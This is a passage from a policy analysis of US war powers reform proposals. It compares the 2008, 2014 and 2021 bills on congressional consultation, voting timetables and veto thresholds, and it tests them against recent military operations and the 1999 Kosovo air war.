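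Protect Democracy's *The Bipartisan and Bicameral Congressional Push to Rebalance National Security Powers* concludes that the definition covers virtually all military actions, and that the 2011 intervention in Libya would certainly have required approval. The wording supports that conclusion, but the definition would also cover operations that many members of Congress would not want to debate in advance. President Carter tried to rescue the hostages in Iran more than five months after their capture, so his administration had ample time to ask for a vote, and the sudden-attack exception would probably not have applied. But a public vote would have warned the Iranians. The 2008 draft and the 2014 bill expressly exempt rescue missions.

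The bill also leaves some room for interpretation. The president's lawyers would make the first legal judgment about whether helping a foreign army makes the United States a party to its war. But they would have much less room to argue than under the 1973 law, where they can dispute whether a bombing campaign involves hostilities at all.

### Three recent operations

**The strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, June 2025.** At the 2009 House hearing, Berman raised the case of a president who bombs another country's nuclear installations to stop it from developing a weapon. The attack might take less than a week, he said, but its consequences could last much longer. Christopher guessed that such a conflict would probably last more than seven days. On June 22, 2025, American bombers and a submarine struck three nuclear sites in Iran in about 25 minutes. Iran fired missiles at an American air base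 in Qatar the next day, and a ceasefire began on June 24.

On the simplest reading, neither the 2008 draft nor the 2014 bill would have covered the strikes on Iran, because the fighting ended within days and nothing indicates that President Trump expected it to last longer. He would not have needed an exception, but the closest fit would have been the one for limited reprisals against state sponsors of terrorism, although the strikes were meant to destroy a nuclear program rather than answer a particular attack. It would have been harder to claim that an attack was imminent, since Iran had not built a nuclear weapon.

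Under a less obvious reading, the strikes would have been covered. Since June 13, American forces had been helping to shoot down Iranian missiles aimed at Israel. If that defense and the bombing were one combat operation, it had already lasted more than a week when the bombers arrived. None of the seven exceptions mentions the defense of an ally. Coverage would therefore have depended on where one operation ended and the next began, which neither text defines.

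Under the 2021 bill, the president would have needed a statute naming Iran before the bombers struck. Trump had been publicly weighing the decision for days, so he could hardly have claimed there was no time for a vote. He could have argued more persuasively that complying would sacrifice surprise, because the bill requires an unclassified report describing the personnel and weapons involved and allows only a limited part of it to be secret.

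American forces destroyed an alleged drug boat in the Caribbean on September 2, 2025, killing 11 people. By the end of the year they had carried out more than 30 such strikes there and in the eastern Pacific, killing more than 100 people. Each strike was brief, but the campaign continued in 2026.

Corker had raised nearly the same problem in 2009, when American drones were striking targets in Pakistan. He asked witnesses before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee whether "surgical" strikes could go on indefinitely without action by Congress. Baker said they could until they became "a continuing combat operation for more than 7 days". A president who treated each boat strike as a separate operation could use that answer to avoid the 2008 draft altogether. The Trump administration would have found this harder to argue than most, because it told Congress in the fall of 2025 that the United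 States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels, which implies a single continuing conflict.

The administration could have cited the exemption for preventing criminal activity abroad. Because it had designated several cartels as terrorist organizations, it could also have tried the exemption for reprisals. If the campaign was one operation, the 2008 draft's conversion rule would have ended either exemption after the first week, and Congress would have had to vote. The 2014 bill lacks that rule, so its crime-prevention exemption would have had no end date.

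The 2021 bill would have required authorization before the first strike. It covers force used anywhere outside the United States, including in international waters, even if the attacks are intermittent. By early November, the administration had argued that the strikes were not hostilities under the 1973 law because they put American personnel in little danger. That argument would have failed under the 2021 bill, whose definition of hostilities includes lethal force by American forces even when no one can return fire.

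Early on January 3, 2026, American aircraft bombed targets in and around Caracas, Venezuela, while special operations forces captured President Nicolás Maduro and his wife. The forces left within hours and took the couple to New York to face criminal charges. The attack killed dozens of people.

The raid was far too short to meet the one-week test. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called it the arrest of two indicted fugitives with military support, which resembles the exception for acts to prevent criminal activity, although arresting someone for past crimes is not the same as preventing new ones. Critics of the raid would have had a stronger argument about what the president expected. Trump said the same day that the United States would "run" Venezuela until a transition and that he had been prepared to launch a second, larger attack. A president who plans for a second attack may expect more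 than a week of combat, but both texts make the test depend on his expectation, which only he knows.

The 2021 bill has no exception for arrests, and its exception for sudden attacks would not have applied because the military had prepared for months. The president would have needed a statute naming Venezuela before the raid. He might have needed one earlier, once the forces gathering in the Caribbean were more likely than not to fight there.

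## Choosing whom the president must consult, and when

When a military action meets the trigger, the president must consult someone in Congress, and the 1973 law lets him choose whom. American Diplomacy's *War Powers Critical Questions of Clarity* (2008) quotes the National War Powers Commission's complaint that "no clear mechanism or requirement exists today" for consultation. The 1973 law does require presidents to consult, but the commission was right that it provides no clear mechanism. The 2008 draft and the 2014 bill would provide one by designating 20 members of Congress by the offices they hold and setting rules on when the president must meet them.

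### Twenty members, chosen by office

The U.S. House text of the 2014 bill gives four seats on the consultation committee to party leaders: the Speaker, the House minority leader, and the Senate majority and minority leaders. The other 16 go to the chair and ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) of the committees in each chamber that handle foreign affairs, the armed services, intelligence and appropriations.

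Every majority seat has a minority counterpart, so Democrats and Republicans would normally hold ten seats each. But the Senate majority leader chairs the committee in odd-numbered Congresses and the Speaker in even-numbered ones, and presumably each serves as vice chair when the other is chair, so a party that controls both chambers would hold both posts. In the Congress elected in 2024, both would have gone to Republicans while a Republican was president.

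The chair and vice chair may jointly hire a permanent, bipartisan staff. Christopher told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that such a staff would let members investigate a president's request fully without depending on the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and military policy. Senators were not persuaded. Ted Kaufman predicted that members would bring aides from their existing committees anyway, which would only put more people in the room. Corker wanted to assign the work to particular aides on those committees, and Kerry asked whether the new body needed any staff. Baker and Hamilton did not press the point and said Congress should decide.

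A stronger argument for the staff is that the 20 members would hold some of the busiest jobs in Congress, and few of them could check an intelligence claim alone. But the 2014 bill gives the staff less than Christopher described. It lets them see the intelligence "considered by the Committee", and no clause obliges the president to show the committee anything beyond his own written reports. For members to judge the evidence for a war, the bill would need to give them a right to see it.

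### Why the law names the members

Christopher wanted the list fixed mainly because, he said, presidents tend to consult people who will agree with them. When David Scott asked at the House Committee on Foreign Affairs hearing whether the president would have any say in choosing the members, Christopher said no.

Presidents have failed to consult even the most obvious members of Congress. In December 1995, as American troops were about to go to Bosnia, Sam Nunn complained in the Senate that President Clinton had promised to send ground forces without consulting him or, as far as he knew, anyone else in Congress. John Warner dated the promise to February 1993, when Nunn chaired the Armed Services Committee. According to the Congressional Record, Warner also recalled that President George H.W. Bush had not consulted Nunn in 1990, when Bush sent a much larger force to the Persian Gulf.

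A fixed list also protects presidents. Hamilton told senators that members left off the list could no longer complain that nobody had consulted them, because Congress would have voted for the arrangement.

Representative Chris Smith, who had chaired the Veterans' Affairs Committee, suggested adding its leaders to the list, arguing that nobody knows the burden of war better than a disabled veteran. Christopher said the commission had wanted to keep the group narrow but that Congress could add whomever it liked. Each addition would bring another point of view but also strengthen a president's argument that the group was too large to trust with a secret.

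### Other ways to build the group

The 1988 Senate measure had two tiers of consultation. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president would regularly consult a core of six: the majority and minority leaders of both chambers, the Speaker, and the Senate's president pro tempore. If a majority of the six asked, he would have to consult a permanent group of 18, made up of the six and the senior members of the foreign affairs, armed services and intelligence committees. By 1995, Nunn was describing a version that also included the appropriations committees.

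The 2014 bill has no equivalent to the core's power to call for a wider meeting. Its committee meets the president when he decides the law requires it, or at intervals once a war is under way. Kerry asked the commissioners whether consultation depended on the president's good faith or there was "any kind of guillotine". Baker conceded that it depended partly on good faith.

A party that controls both chambers holds four of the six core seats, so if it is also the president's party, its leaders can decline to call the larger group. The sponsors may not have minded this limit on the core's power in 1988, when Democrats controlled both chambers and a Republican was president. A drafter who wants the power to work when one party holds both Congress and the presidency should let the minority members use it, perhaps by allowing any three of the six to call a meeting.

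In 1993 Hamilton introduced H.R. 3405, which would have created a Standing Consultative Group. The Speaker and the Senate majority leader would have appointed its members after consulting the minority leaders. They could have chosen people who knew the region in question, but they could also have left out difficult colleagues. The commission's list, which Hamilton helped write 15 years later, avoids that problem.

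Some members doubted that the law had to change. Dante Fascell argued in 1988 that Congress could designate a group without amending the War Powers Resolution. Lloyd Cutler, a former White House counsel to Presidents Carter and Clinton, suggested in a 1995 article that the president could invite the congressional leaders and the senior members of the main committees to National Security Council discussions of a possible use of force. He thought this raised no constitutional problem, since the council only advises. Warner placed the article in the Congressional Record.

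Under Cutler's plan, members of Congress would hear the options while officials were still comparing them, earlier than under most bills. But a president who did not want their views could choose not to invite them. Fascell's version has the same weakness. Congress can name a group on its own, but it needs a law to require the president to meet with that group.

The 2021 bill has no standing consultation group. The president must consult congressional leaders, but his written report goes to six committees and to any member of Congress who asks for it. This wide distribution suits a bill that requires the whole Congress to approve a war before it begins, because members need the information to vote. But it shares the information far more widely than a president planning a surprise attack would accept.

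### What counts as consultation

The commission defined consultation as a timely exchange of views, and Christopher stressed that notification alone would not count. The House text of the 2014 bill requires the president to consult before ordering forces into a significant armed conflict, early enough to discuss "whether to engage" in it. A meeting about how to fight, held after he had already decided to go to war, would not meet that requirement.

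Before giving the order, the president must also send the committee a classified report on why the conflict is necessary, what he hopes to achieve, and how large and long he expects it to be. Once the fighting starts, he must consult the committee at least every two months until it ends.

These rules put into the statute much, but not all, of what the drafters of the 1973 law left in a committee report. The 2014 bill does not expressly require the president to take part in person or to share all relevant information. It also sets no quorum and requires no minutes. A president could argue that he had complied by sending an official to describe his plans to the few members who were in Washington that day.

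The duty to consult may also come too late. Nunn complained that by the time Congress debated the Bosnia deployment, Clinton had made a promise to allies that the country could not easily break. When presidents make such commitments alone, he said, "the cards are already dealt." Clinton made his promise more than two years before the troops deployed, and the mission was peacekeeping, so a duty to consult before ordering troops into combat would not have covered the promise.

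Regular meetings might have let members of Congress ask the president about plans for war with Iraq. Lugar recalled that in the summer of 2002, public statements by Vice President Cheney and others made him worry that the country might be at war before Congress returned in the fall. Later he heard rumors that the army would have to attack before the hot weather. He told his colleagues on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that there was no committee in which members could have asked the president whether that was true. The 2014 bill requires regular consultation but does not specify how often. A drafter could use the two-month interval that the bill reserves for wars.

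#### The three-day delay

The president may delay both the consultation and the report until no later than three calendar days after the conflict begins if he determines that an emergency or the need for secrecy prevents them beforehand.

When Smith worried that a president might treat everything as secret, Baker replied that even a president acting in bad faith could keep a conflict from the committee "for 3 days but no more than that". Advice could matter most in those days. Corker pointed out, and Baker agreed, that the safety of American troops is at stake in nearly every operation, so a president could nearly always claim the delay. By the time he consulted the committee, the country would be "semiengaged", and an operation that already has Americans in danger is hard to undo.

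Secrecy is sometimes vital, but that does not justify telling no one in Congress. In April 1980, shortly before the attempt to rescue the hostages in Iran, President Carter outlined a rescue plan to Robert Byrd, the Senate majority leader, but did not tell him that the mission had begun. It failed because helicopters broke down, not because Byrd had talked. According to the Congressional Research Service, Frank Church, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, concluded from the episode that consultation meant giving Congress a chance to take part in the decision, and that the president should not be the only judge of whether consultation was possible.

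The 2014 bill follows the first rule but not the second, because the president alone decides whether to delay consultation. A drafter could tighten it by requiring the president to tell at least the four party leaders beforehand and to give the full committee written reasons for leaving out the other members. The law on covert action already requires written reasons when a president limits who is told.

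The delay also leaves the bill with no consultation deadline for operations that run longer than expected. If the president honestly expected an operation to finish in five days and it is still going on the eighth, it becomes a significant armed conflict. He can no longer consult before ordering it, and the three-day allowance applies only to secrecy and emergencies. Presumably he should consult at once.

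### Briefings after the decision

Presidents have often gathered congressional leaders before an attack. They have usually done so after making up their minds.

During the *Mayaguez* crisis of 1975, President Ford's aides contacted 21 members of Congress about the military measures he had directed, one more than the consultation committee would have. Since the aides had contacted enough members, the dispute that followed was over whether informing them counted as consulting them.

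President Reagan signed the order to invade Grenada at 6 p.m. on October 24, 1983, and met several congressional leaders at 8 p.m., according to the Congressional Research Service (1983). The landings began early the next morning. Reagan could still have called them off, but the leaders were asking him to reverse a decision, which is a harder request than one made before he had decided.

In April 1986, President Reagan briefed members of Congress on the Libya raid when the bombers were already in the air. The flight lasted hours because some European governments had made it difficult for the planes to cross their territory. Senator Richard Lugar told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in 2009 that the group Reagan briefed looked very much like the one the National War Powers Commission was proposing. He said it included senior members of the foreign relations, armed services and intelligence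 committees, and that he still had a photograph of them around the table.

Lugar's view that the meeting was acceptable consultation depends on the possibility that Reagan would have recalled the planes. Lugar remembered enough anxiety or disagreement in the room to keep the discussion going, but nobody can know whether a strong objection would have changed the president's mind. The meeting failed the standard the House committee set in 1973, because Reagan was no longer asking for advice on a pending decision.

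Reagan's meeting about the Libya raid would also have failed the 2014 bill's main rule, since the order came before the exchange of views. But Baker cited the raid as a good example of when a president could use the three-day delay, so a president who repeated Reagan's meeting would have done more than the exception required. Lugar noted that the raid was probably too short for the law to apply at all.

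### The Gang of Eight

The president must normally report covert actions to the intelligence committees of both chambers, but in extraordinary circumstances he may report only to the Gang of Eight: the four party leaders and the chairs and ranking members of those committees. All eight would sit on the consultation committee, so their experience is the best available guide to how it might work.

Much of that experience comes from a secret surveillance program. In October 2001, President George W. Bush authorized the National Security Agency to intercept some international communications of people in the United States without the warrants that a 1978 law required. His administration briefed a few congressional leaders and senior members of the intelligence committees, but kept the program from nearly everyone else in Congress until the *New York Times* revealed it in December 2005.

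Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, attended a briefing in July 2003 and sent Vice President Cheney a handwritten letter the same day. He wrote that because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, and could not consult his staff or outside counsel, he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities". He kept a copy in a sealed envelope.

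Rockefeller had the information that oversight requires, but he could not ask his committee to investigate because most of its members did not know about the program. For the same reason, he could not ask the Senate to change the law or withhold money.

The members could not establish afterward what they had agreed to. In March 2004, when Justice Department lawyers refused to certify that part of the program was legal, the White House called in the Gang of Eight. Alberto Gonzales, then the White House counsel, later testified that the members had agreed the program should continue. Several Democrats who attended denied it. Because there was no record that both sides accepted, the administration could treat the meeting as an endorsement.

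The Congressional Research Service concluded in January 2006 that briefing so few members appeared inconsistent with the law. The Gang of Eight exception covers covert actions, and collecting intelligence is not normally one. Drafters of a consultation law face a similar risk that a president will use a small group for purposes Congress never intended.

After the 2009 hearing, Feingold asked Hamilton in writing why a structure like the Gang of Eight should be extended to war if that group had not provided enough oversight of wiretapping and interrogation. Hamilton declined to judge recent events, but answered that the commission's group was larger, with 20 leaders from both parties, and that the whole Congress would have to vote.

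The vote is the better of his two answers. Twenty people at Rockefeller's briefing, under the same restrictions, would have been as stuck as he was. A staff cleared to see the intelligence would have met his particular complaint, but the commissioners were more willing to give up that feature than any other. In *Who Makes War?*, a blog post on the commission's report, Stewart (2008) objected more generally that when presidents consult the intelligence committees in secret, members seem either to "rubber-stamp truly unwise policies" or to object where nobody can hear them.

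A war is harder to keep secret than a wiretap, so members of a consultation committee could at least oppose it openly once it began, though they could not reveal the classified reasons for their opposition. Minutes of each meeting, with any written objections attached, would prevent a president from claiming support that members had not given, but members still could not make those reasons public.

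### Who knew in June 2025 and January 2026

Before American forces struck Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the White House notified the Republican leaders of both chambers, Speaker Mike Johnson and Senator John Thune. The White House said it had also reached Senator Chuck Schumer before the strikes and had tried to reach Representative Hakeem Jeffries, who did not pick up. According to Democratic accounts, Schumer's notice was perfunctory and gave no details. Mark Warner and Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, heard nothing beforehand, although both belonged to the Gang of Eight. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told reporters that the administration had notified Congress after the planes were safely out.

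This was the habit Christopher had described, and it supports his case for a list fixed by law. The four Democrats held the same kinds of office as the Republicans the White House might call. But a list would have helped only if the law had also applied to the strikes and the president had not claimed the three-day delay.

The administration notified nobody in Congress before the January 2026 raid that captured Nicolás Maduro. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said officials could not announce that kind of mission to Congress in advance, and President Trump said Congress tends to leak. Two days after the raid, officials privately briefed the Gang of Eight and the senior members of the foreign affairs and armed services committees, who hold 16 of the 20 offices on the 2014 bill's list. If the bill had covered the raid, the administration could have invoked secrecy to delay consultation and come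 close to complying by also inviting the four senior appropriators.

The Venezuelan case also shows the limits of regular meetings. Rubio and Hegseth had briefed members on the campaign in the weeks before the raid. Several Democrats said afterward that the two had assured them the aim was not to change Venezuela's government. The administration could answer that it had seized one man under indictment and left the rest of his government in place. Either way, the members who attended those briefings had not learned of the plan to seize him.

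### Does a select group replace Congress?

Ron Paul objected to the committee in principle. "The responsibility for war is the Congress, not a select group," he told the commissioners at the House Committee on Foreign Affairs hearing. He imagined a president who starts a war, comes to the group a week later, and hears its members agree that he had better go ahead. The group would seem to have given an approval that only the full Congress can give.

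Baker again argued from existing practice that presidents would act anyway, so it was better for them to consult someone. Hamilton pointed out to senators that the committee could not legislate or authorize money, and Christopher called it a conduit through which a president could speak to all 535 members of Congress.

Those answers address the legal form of Paul's objection, because the committee would not vote on a war and nothing it told a president would authorize one. Those answers do less to address Feingold's practical version, which concerned access to information. In 2002 Feingold was a fairly junior member of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and did not sit on the Intelligence Committee, but he could still go to a secure room and question CIA officials about Iraq. He recalled that their tone was "rather tepid", which helped persuade him that the public case for war was wrong.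 He feared that under the new law only a "gang of 12" would get such access.

Hamilton replied that the committee would bring more members into the most sensitive discussions than current practice did. (The committee would have 20 members, not the number Feingold gave.) Kerry added that no law had given Feingold his access in 2002. The chairs and ranking members of the committees had arranged it, and they could keep arranging such access because they would also sit on the new committee.

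The 2014 bill sends the president's classified report to the consultation committee. Other members of Congress could be shown the report, but the bill does not require it. Every member must then vote on a resolution that approves the use of force for the conflict "covered in the report", so most would be voting on a war defined by a document they had no right to read.

That is a flaw in the drafting more than in the idea of a committee. The 2021 bill offers one fix by letting any member request the president's report. A less drastic fix would let every member read the classified report in a secure room before the vote. Many members might not read it. Senators could read the full classified assessment of Iraq's weapons before they voted in 2002, but congressional aides later told the *Washington Post* that no more than six had read past the summary. Still, Feingold's case suggests that the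 few who do read such a report may be the ones who most need to.

### Does consultation replace a vote?

Berman and Feingold both feared that a meeting with the committee would come to replace an advance vote. Feingold warned that a president who had been through the process Congress itself had designed could say that he had "even less need to go through a formal vote".

Baker replied that presidents seek votes for the political support. This is somewhat persuasive, because a meeting with 20 people would provide much less support than a majority of each chamber. When Feingold pressed him, Baker pointed to the draft's requirement of a vote within 30 days. Feingold answered that a vote 30 days after the invasion of Iraq would not have helped much.

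Neither Berman nor Feingold cited the surveillance program on this point, though it offers some of the best evidence. When it became public in December 2005, President Bush defended it partly by noting that his administration had briefed congressional leaders "more than a dozen times". Gonzales, by then attorney general, said the administration had not asked Congress to change the 1978 law because officials had discussed the idea with certain members, who advised them that it would be difficult, if not impossible. Much as the two men feared, a private conversation with a few members had replaced a request to the whole Congress, and the administration later used that conversation to defend not having made one.

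The comparison is inexact because a president could keep the surveillance program secret for years and did not need public support for it, while a long war needs public support from the start. Baker's argument is therefore strongest for a large invasion, which a president would be reckless to begin without a vote, and weakest for air campaigns and raids. These carry less political risk, and a president may want only to be able to say that he followed the rules.

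The dispute depends on why presidents ask Congress for votes. If Baker is right that they want its support, a committee would change little. If they also ask because members complain of being ignored, a committee that resolves that complaint would remove one reason to ask. Hamilton cited an end to such complaints as one of the committee's advantages.

A drafter can leave the question open and still provide that consulting the committee is not evidence that Congress has approved a war. The bill could also require the president to explain in his report why he did not seek a vote first. The 2014 bill does neither. Its general provision that complying with the act will not prejudice either branch's constitutional powers helps a little, but would not stop a president from telling the public that congressional leaders had raised no objection.

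## Requiring a vote and deciding what silence means

Under the 2008 draft and the 2014 bill, a president can consult the committee and then go to war without a vote, but the sponsors expected Congress to vote soon afterward. Kerry valued the vote as much as the consultation. At the Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing, he pointed out that the Constitution lets Congress declare war but does not require it to take a position, and that during Vietnam Congress had neither declared war nor used its power over funding. Baker agreed and thought it reasonable to expect Congress to take a position after 30 days.

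The 2014 bill does not guarantee that vote, however, and under both texts a president can lose it and carry on with the war.

### What has to happen by day 30

Christopher told both committees that Congress would have to vote within 30 days, and the National War Powers Commission described its draft the same way. Fisher read the clauses and found a slower timetable. The consultation committee would have until day 30 to introduce a concurrent resolution of approval. Congress would then have seven days for committee work and five for floor action, but the draft did not make clear whether the 12 days covered both chambers together or each in turn. The last vote could therefore come between day 42 and day 54.

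The 2014 bill replaces the concurrent resolution with a joint one. The U.S. Senate text sets out these steps:

1. By day 30, unless Congress has already declared war or authorized the conflict by statute, the Speaker and the Senate majority leader must introduce a resolution of approval.
2. The resolution goes to the foreign affairs committee of each chamber. A committee that has not reported it after seven calendar days loses control of it, and it moves to the chamber's calendar.
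3. Any member may then move to take it up. The chamber votes on that motion without debate, and a simple majority decides.
4. If the motion succeeds, the chamber debates the resolution for at most ten hours, cannot amend or postpone it, and votes as soon as debate ends.

The bill requires leaders only to introduce the resolution by day 30. If they wait until then and the committee does nothing, the resolution reaches the floor on about day 37, and the bill sets no date by which either chamber must vote on it. A majority that wants to avoid the question can defeat the motion to take it up. Members may repeat that motion as often as they like, which at least forces their colleagues to vote on whether to consider the resolution, but a member can explain away a procedural vote much more easily than a vote on the war itself. According to Fisher, the 2008 draft did set a time limit for floor action,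 and a drafter could restore it.

The prescribed wording causes another problem, because the resolution must approve the conflict "covered in the report submitted" by the president and give that report's date. A president who denied that he was fighting a significant armed conflict would submit no report, so the leaders would have no date to enter. The 30 days would still run, because they start with the deployment. But the bill would bring back a weakness of the 1973 law, under which presidents avoid the deadline by how they word their reports. Naming the conflict in the resolution instead of citing a report would solve this.

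The bill expressly states that each chamber could also change these procedures at any time, because the Constitution lets each chamber set its own rules. A statute therefore cannot guarantee that Congress will vote. It can only make a vote harder to avoid and settle what happens if Congress does not hold one.

### A disapproval that orders nothing

If a chamber rejects the resolution of approval, its members may introduce a joint resolution of disapproval, which skips committee and gets the same ten-hour limit on debate. But the 2014 bill offers this fast track only in a chamber that "has voted against passage" of the approval resolution. A majority that refused to take up the approval resolution would therefore also block the fast track for disapproval. Members could still introduce any other measure on the war, but without a fast track to the floor.

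Senators would probably have a way around this. The 2014 bill repeals only the War Powers Resolution, and the Senate's fast track for measures ordering a withdrawal comes from the separate 1983 statute. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Senate first passed a resolution under that procedure in December 2018, when it voted to remove American forces from hostilities in Yemen. Representatives would lose their only fast track because it is part of the War Powers Resolution.

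The Yemen resolution also differs from the 2014 bill's disapproval in what it would require. The bill's wording is only that Congress "disapproves the use of members of the Armed Forces" for the conflict in question, which does not require the president to withdraw them or do anything else. Berman had described the commission's version to the House Committee on Foreign Affairs as requiring an end to the military involvement, and most people discussing the proposal seem to have assumed the same.

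Such a resolution would still matter if Congress enacted it over a veto. In a 1952 case about President Truman's seizure of the steel mills, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is at its lowest when he acts against the will of Congress. A formal disapproval would be good evidence of that will. But the president's lawyers could reply that Congress had only expressed an opinion, and would have ordered a withdrawal if it had wanted one. It would be odd to win two-thirds of both chambers and leave that argument open when the drafter could prevent it by adding the words "and directs the president to remove them."

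In a July 2008 *Legal Times* article, Fisher questioned why Congress should have to vote twice and argued that the matter should end if either chamber rejects the approval. David Scott asked the commissioners why Congress needed a vote of disapproval when it could simply refuse to fund the war. Christopher answered that the vote would show the public that Congress had disapproved of the war, not merely failed to approve it. Hamilton added that spending bills take time to come up. These are fair reasons for a second vote, but they do not address Fisher's complaint that losing the first vote would have no effect on the president.

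### How many votes it takes

If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. So if the default is for a war to continue, a president willing to use his veto can keep it going with the support of either 34 senators or 146 representatives.

Under a default to stop, the president needs Congress to pass an authorization. That takes 218 representatives and either 51 senators or 50 and the vice president's tie-breaking vote. If senators can filibuster the authorization by prolonging debate, he needs 60 of them to vote to end the debate.

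| What the law provides | Support the president needs to continue | Opposition needed to end the war |
|---|---|---|
| Default to continue | 34 senators or 146 representatives | 67 senators and 290 representatives |
| Default to stop, with a fast track for approval | 50 senators, the vice president and 218 representatives | 51 senators or 218 representatives |
| Default to stop, with no fast track for approval | 60 senators and 218 representatives | 41 senators or 218 representatives |

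If only 40 senators and 180 representatives support a war, it can still continue under a default to continue, even though most of Congress opposes it. If 55 senators and 240 representatives support the war, a default to stop would let the other 45 senators end it against the wishes of majorities in both chambers, provided those senators could filibuster the authorization.

Critics of the 2008 draft dwelt on the first result and had little to say about the second. Anyone who wants majorities to decide has to worry about both. If silence ends a war, as it would under the 2021 bill, a fast track for approval matters at least as much as one for disapproval. If only measures to stop a war had a fast track, 41 senators could end it by filibustering its approval. The 1973 law avoids this, on paper, by giving approvals their own timetable, which also covers disagreements between the chambers. The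 Congressional Research Service explains that negotiators from the two chambers must file an agreed text at least four days before the 60-day deadline, and that both chambers must vote on it before then.

Baker replied to Ron Paul's objection about a third of Congress that the veto "happens to be in the Constitution" and that Paul could seek an amendment. When Paul persisted, Baker told him he was wrong, because the draft gave members "not only a right to vote but a duty to vote", and a member whose side was outvoted had simply lost.

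Baker was right that no statute can take away the president's constitutional veto. But the veto can protect a war only when opponents have to pass a measure to stop it. If a war had to end unless Congress approved it, the president would have nothing to veto. The commission instead chose to let a war continue unless Congress passes a measure to stop it, and the president can veto that measure. Requiring a vote also does not answer Paul's objection, because opponents can defeat a resolution of approval and still not stop the war.

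### The case that the design favors presidents

Fisher also called the one-third rule "flatly unconstitutional" because he believed only Congress can take the country from peace to war. He saw nothing improper in a legislature answering a president's request for a war, or for the money to fight one, by ignoring it. His example was October 2002, when President Bush asked for authority to use force against Iraq. Fisher thought Congress should have set the request aside and told the administration to send United Nations inspectors to find out more. Congress instead voted on poor information, and he blamed the pressure to vote.

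This argument is persuasive about requests made before a war, when silence leaves the country at peace. It is less helpful once fighting has begun, because the effect of silence then depends on the law. Fisher could not rely on the 1973 law here either, because he regards the 60 to 90 days it allows as an abdication by Congress. He holds that a president needs approval before fighting begins, except to repel an attack.

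His worry about rushed votes applies more strongly to a vote on day 30 than to the 2002 vote. Troops would already be in combat, and members who voted against the war would risk appearing to abandon them. Paul said this was why Congress had never been able to cut off money for Korea or Vietnam. If Hamilton was right that Congress would nearly always support the president, a forced vote would mostly give congressional approval to wars that presidents had started alone.

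Michael Glennon, a law professor at Tufts University and former legal counsel to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, called the commission's proposals "an illusory solution to a non-problem" in *The War Powers Resolution, Once Again* (2009). The commission worried that Congress sometimes stays silent after a president uses force on his own, but Glennon thought the problem was that the president had used force without authority in the first place. He argued that Congress has no obligation to say anything when a president presents it with an unconstitutional war that has already begun, though it would often do well to speak, and that dealing with the violation is partly a job for the courts.

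Glennon also noticed that the commission's draft omits the 1973 law's clause denying the president any new authority to make war. The draft's statement that it does not "enhance" either branch's constitutional powers partly serves the same purpose. But a president could still argue that a law that sets out how he enters a significant armed conflict implies that he may enter one. The Justice Department made a similar argument in 1994, as American troops deployed to Haiti. It said the structure of the 1973 law presupposed some presidential power to send forces abroad, even though that law contains the disclaimer. The 2014 bill also omits the disclaimer.

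Opinio Juris' *Glennon Pans Baker-Christopher War Powers Report* (2009), a post on an international law blog, agreed with Glennon that the commission had added little and correctly predicted that Congress would not pass the commission's proposed act. The post was also doubtful about other legislative repairs, including one that Glennon supported.

Don Wolfensberger, a former staff director of the House Rules Committee, made a more practical argument in the July 2008 Roll Call article. He wrote that if he were either presidential candidate, he would endorse the commission's plan "in a heartbeat". When presidents asked for authority to use force in 1991, 2001 and 2002, Congress could bargain over the terms and write conditions into a law that the president then signed. Conditions in a concurrent resolution would be worthless. Wolfensberger expected that no future president would ask for a binding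 law if a non-binding endorsement were available.

Christopher's own evidence supports the claim that conditions matter. In a written answer to Feingold, he noted that Congress had tied the 1991 authorization to existing United Nations resolutions. He wrote that there was a strong argument that the president would have exceeded his authority by overthrowing Iraq's government once Iraqi forces had left Kuwait. He also cited the law that let American troops stay in Lebanon for 18 months.

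The 2014 bill partly answers this criticism. Its resolution of approval would be a statute, so by passing it Congress would authorize the war in the ordinary legal sense. But the bill fixes the resolution's wording and forbids amendments, so members could not add an end date, exclude a country or rule out ground troops. The only limits would come from the president's report, which the resolution incorporates by reference.

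Fixed wording prevents the chambers from passing different versions and then failing to reconcile them, and it keeps opponents from stalling the resolution with amendments. Congress could still write its own authorization, with conditions, before day 30. But the president would know an unconditional text was coming, so he would have less reason to accept anything narrower. A drafter could keep the speed and restore some of Congress's bargaining power by having the prescribed text expire after a set period, such as the two years that the 2021 bill allows.

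### Teeth

Russ Carnahan, a Democrat from Missouri, asked the commissioners what "teeth" their proposal had that the current law lacked. Baker replied that a president who ignored so clear a statute would suffer "diminished political support" for the war. Baker also agreed with Dan Burton that the only real teeth were public opinion. Burton then said that a president who was "hell bent to go ahead with a conflict" despite strong disagreement from Congress could still do so, and that his constitutional authority would be unimpaired. Baker agreed with that as well.

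Baker thought the proposal would still matter. He told Corker that a president whose veto Congress had overridden would find it "extraordinarily difficult" to keep political support for a war, and that defying such a vote would be "very risky business". Christopher suggested that even after a successful veto, Congress could use its internal rules against the war, for instance by letting any member object to military spending. That would be a step toward cutting off the money, but Congress would have to take it separately.

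The commissioners also did not expect help from judges. Donald Payne, a Democrat from New Jersey, asked whether a court would be more willing to hear a suit under the new act than under the old one. Baker did not think so, and Hamilton said the commission's lawyers had all agreed that courts stay out of such disputes.

They may have understated the case for their own proposal. In *Dellums v. Bush*, a 1990 case that Glennon cites, a federal judge refused a request from a group of members of Congress to block the coming war with Iraq, because a majority of Congress had not yet taken a position. But he did not accept that the question was entirely beyond the courts. If a chamber had formally refused to approve a war, members who sued could at least show that they were not speaking only for themselves. This advantage of a forced vote over silence is modest, because later courts have been less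 receptive to such suits.

Public opinion can restrain a president in some wars. A president who sends a large army abroad needs voters to put up with casualties and costs for months or years, and losing a recorded vote in Congress would hurt him. An air campaign with few American deaths demands much less of the public, so a president could probably withstand the bad press until it was over.

### Kosovo, 1999

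The 1999 air war over Kosovo is a useful test, because Congress held nearly every vote that a reformer could ask for. On March 23 the Senate voted 58 to 41 for a concurrent resolution authorizing air strikes against Yugoslavia, whose forces were attacking ethnic Albanians in the province. NATO began bombing the next day. On April 28, five weeks into the campaign, the House voted on four measures:

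- It passed a bill to bar money for ground troops unless Congress authorized them, by 249 to 180.
- It refused to direct the president to remove American forces, by 139 to 290.
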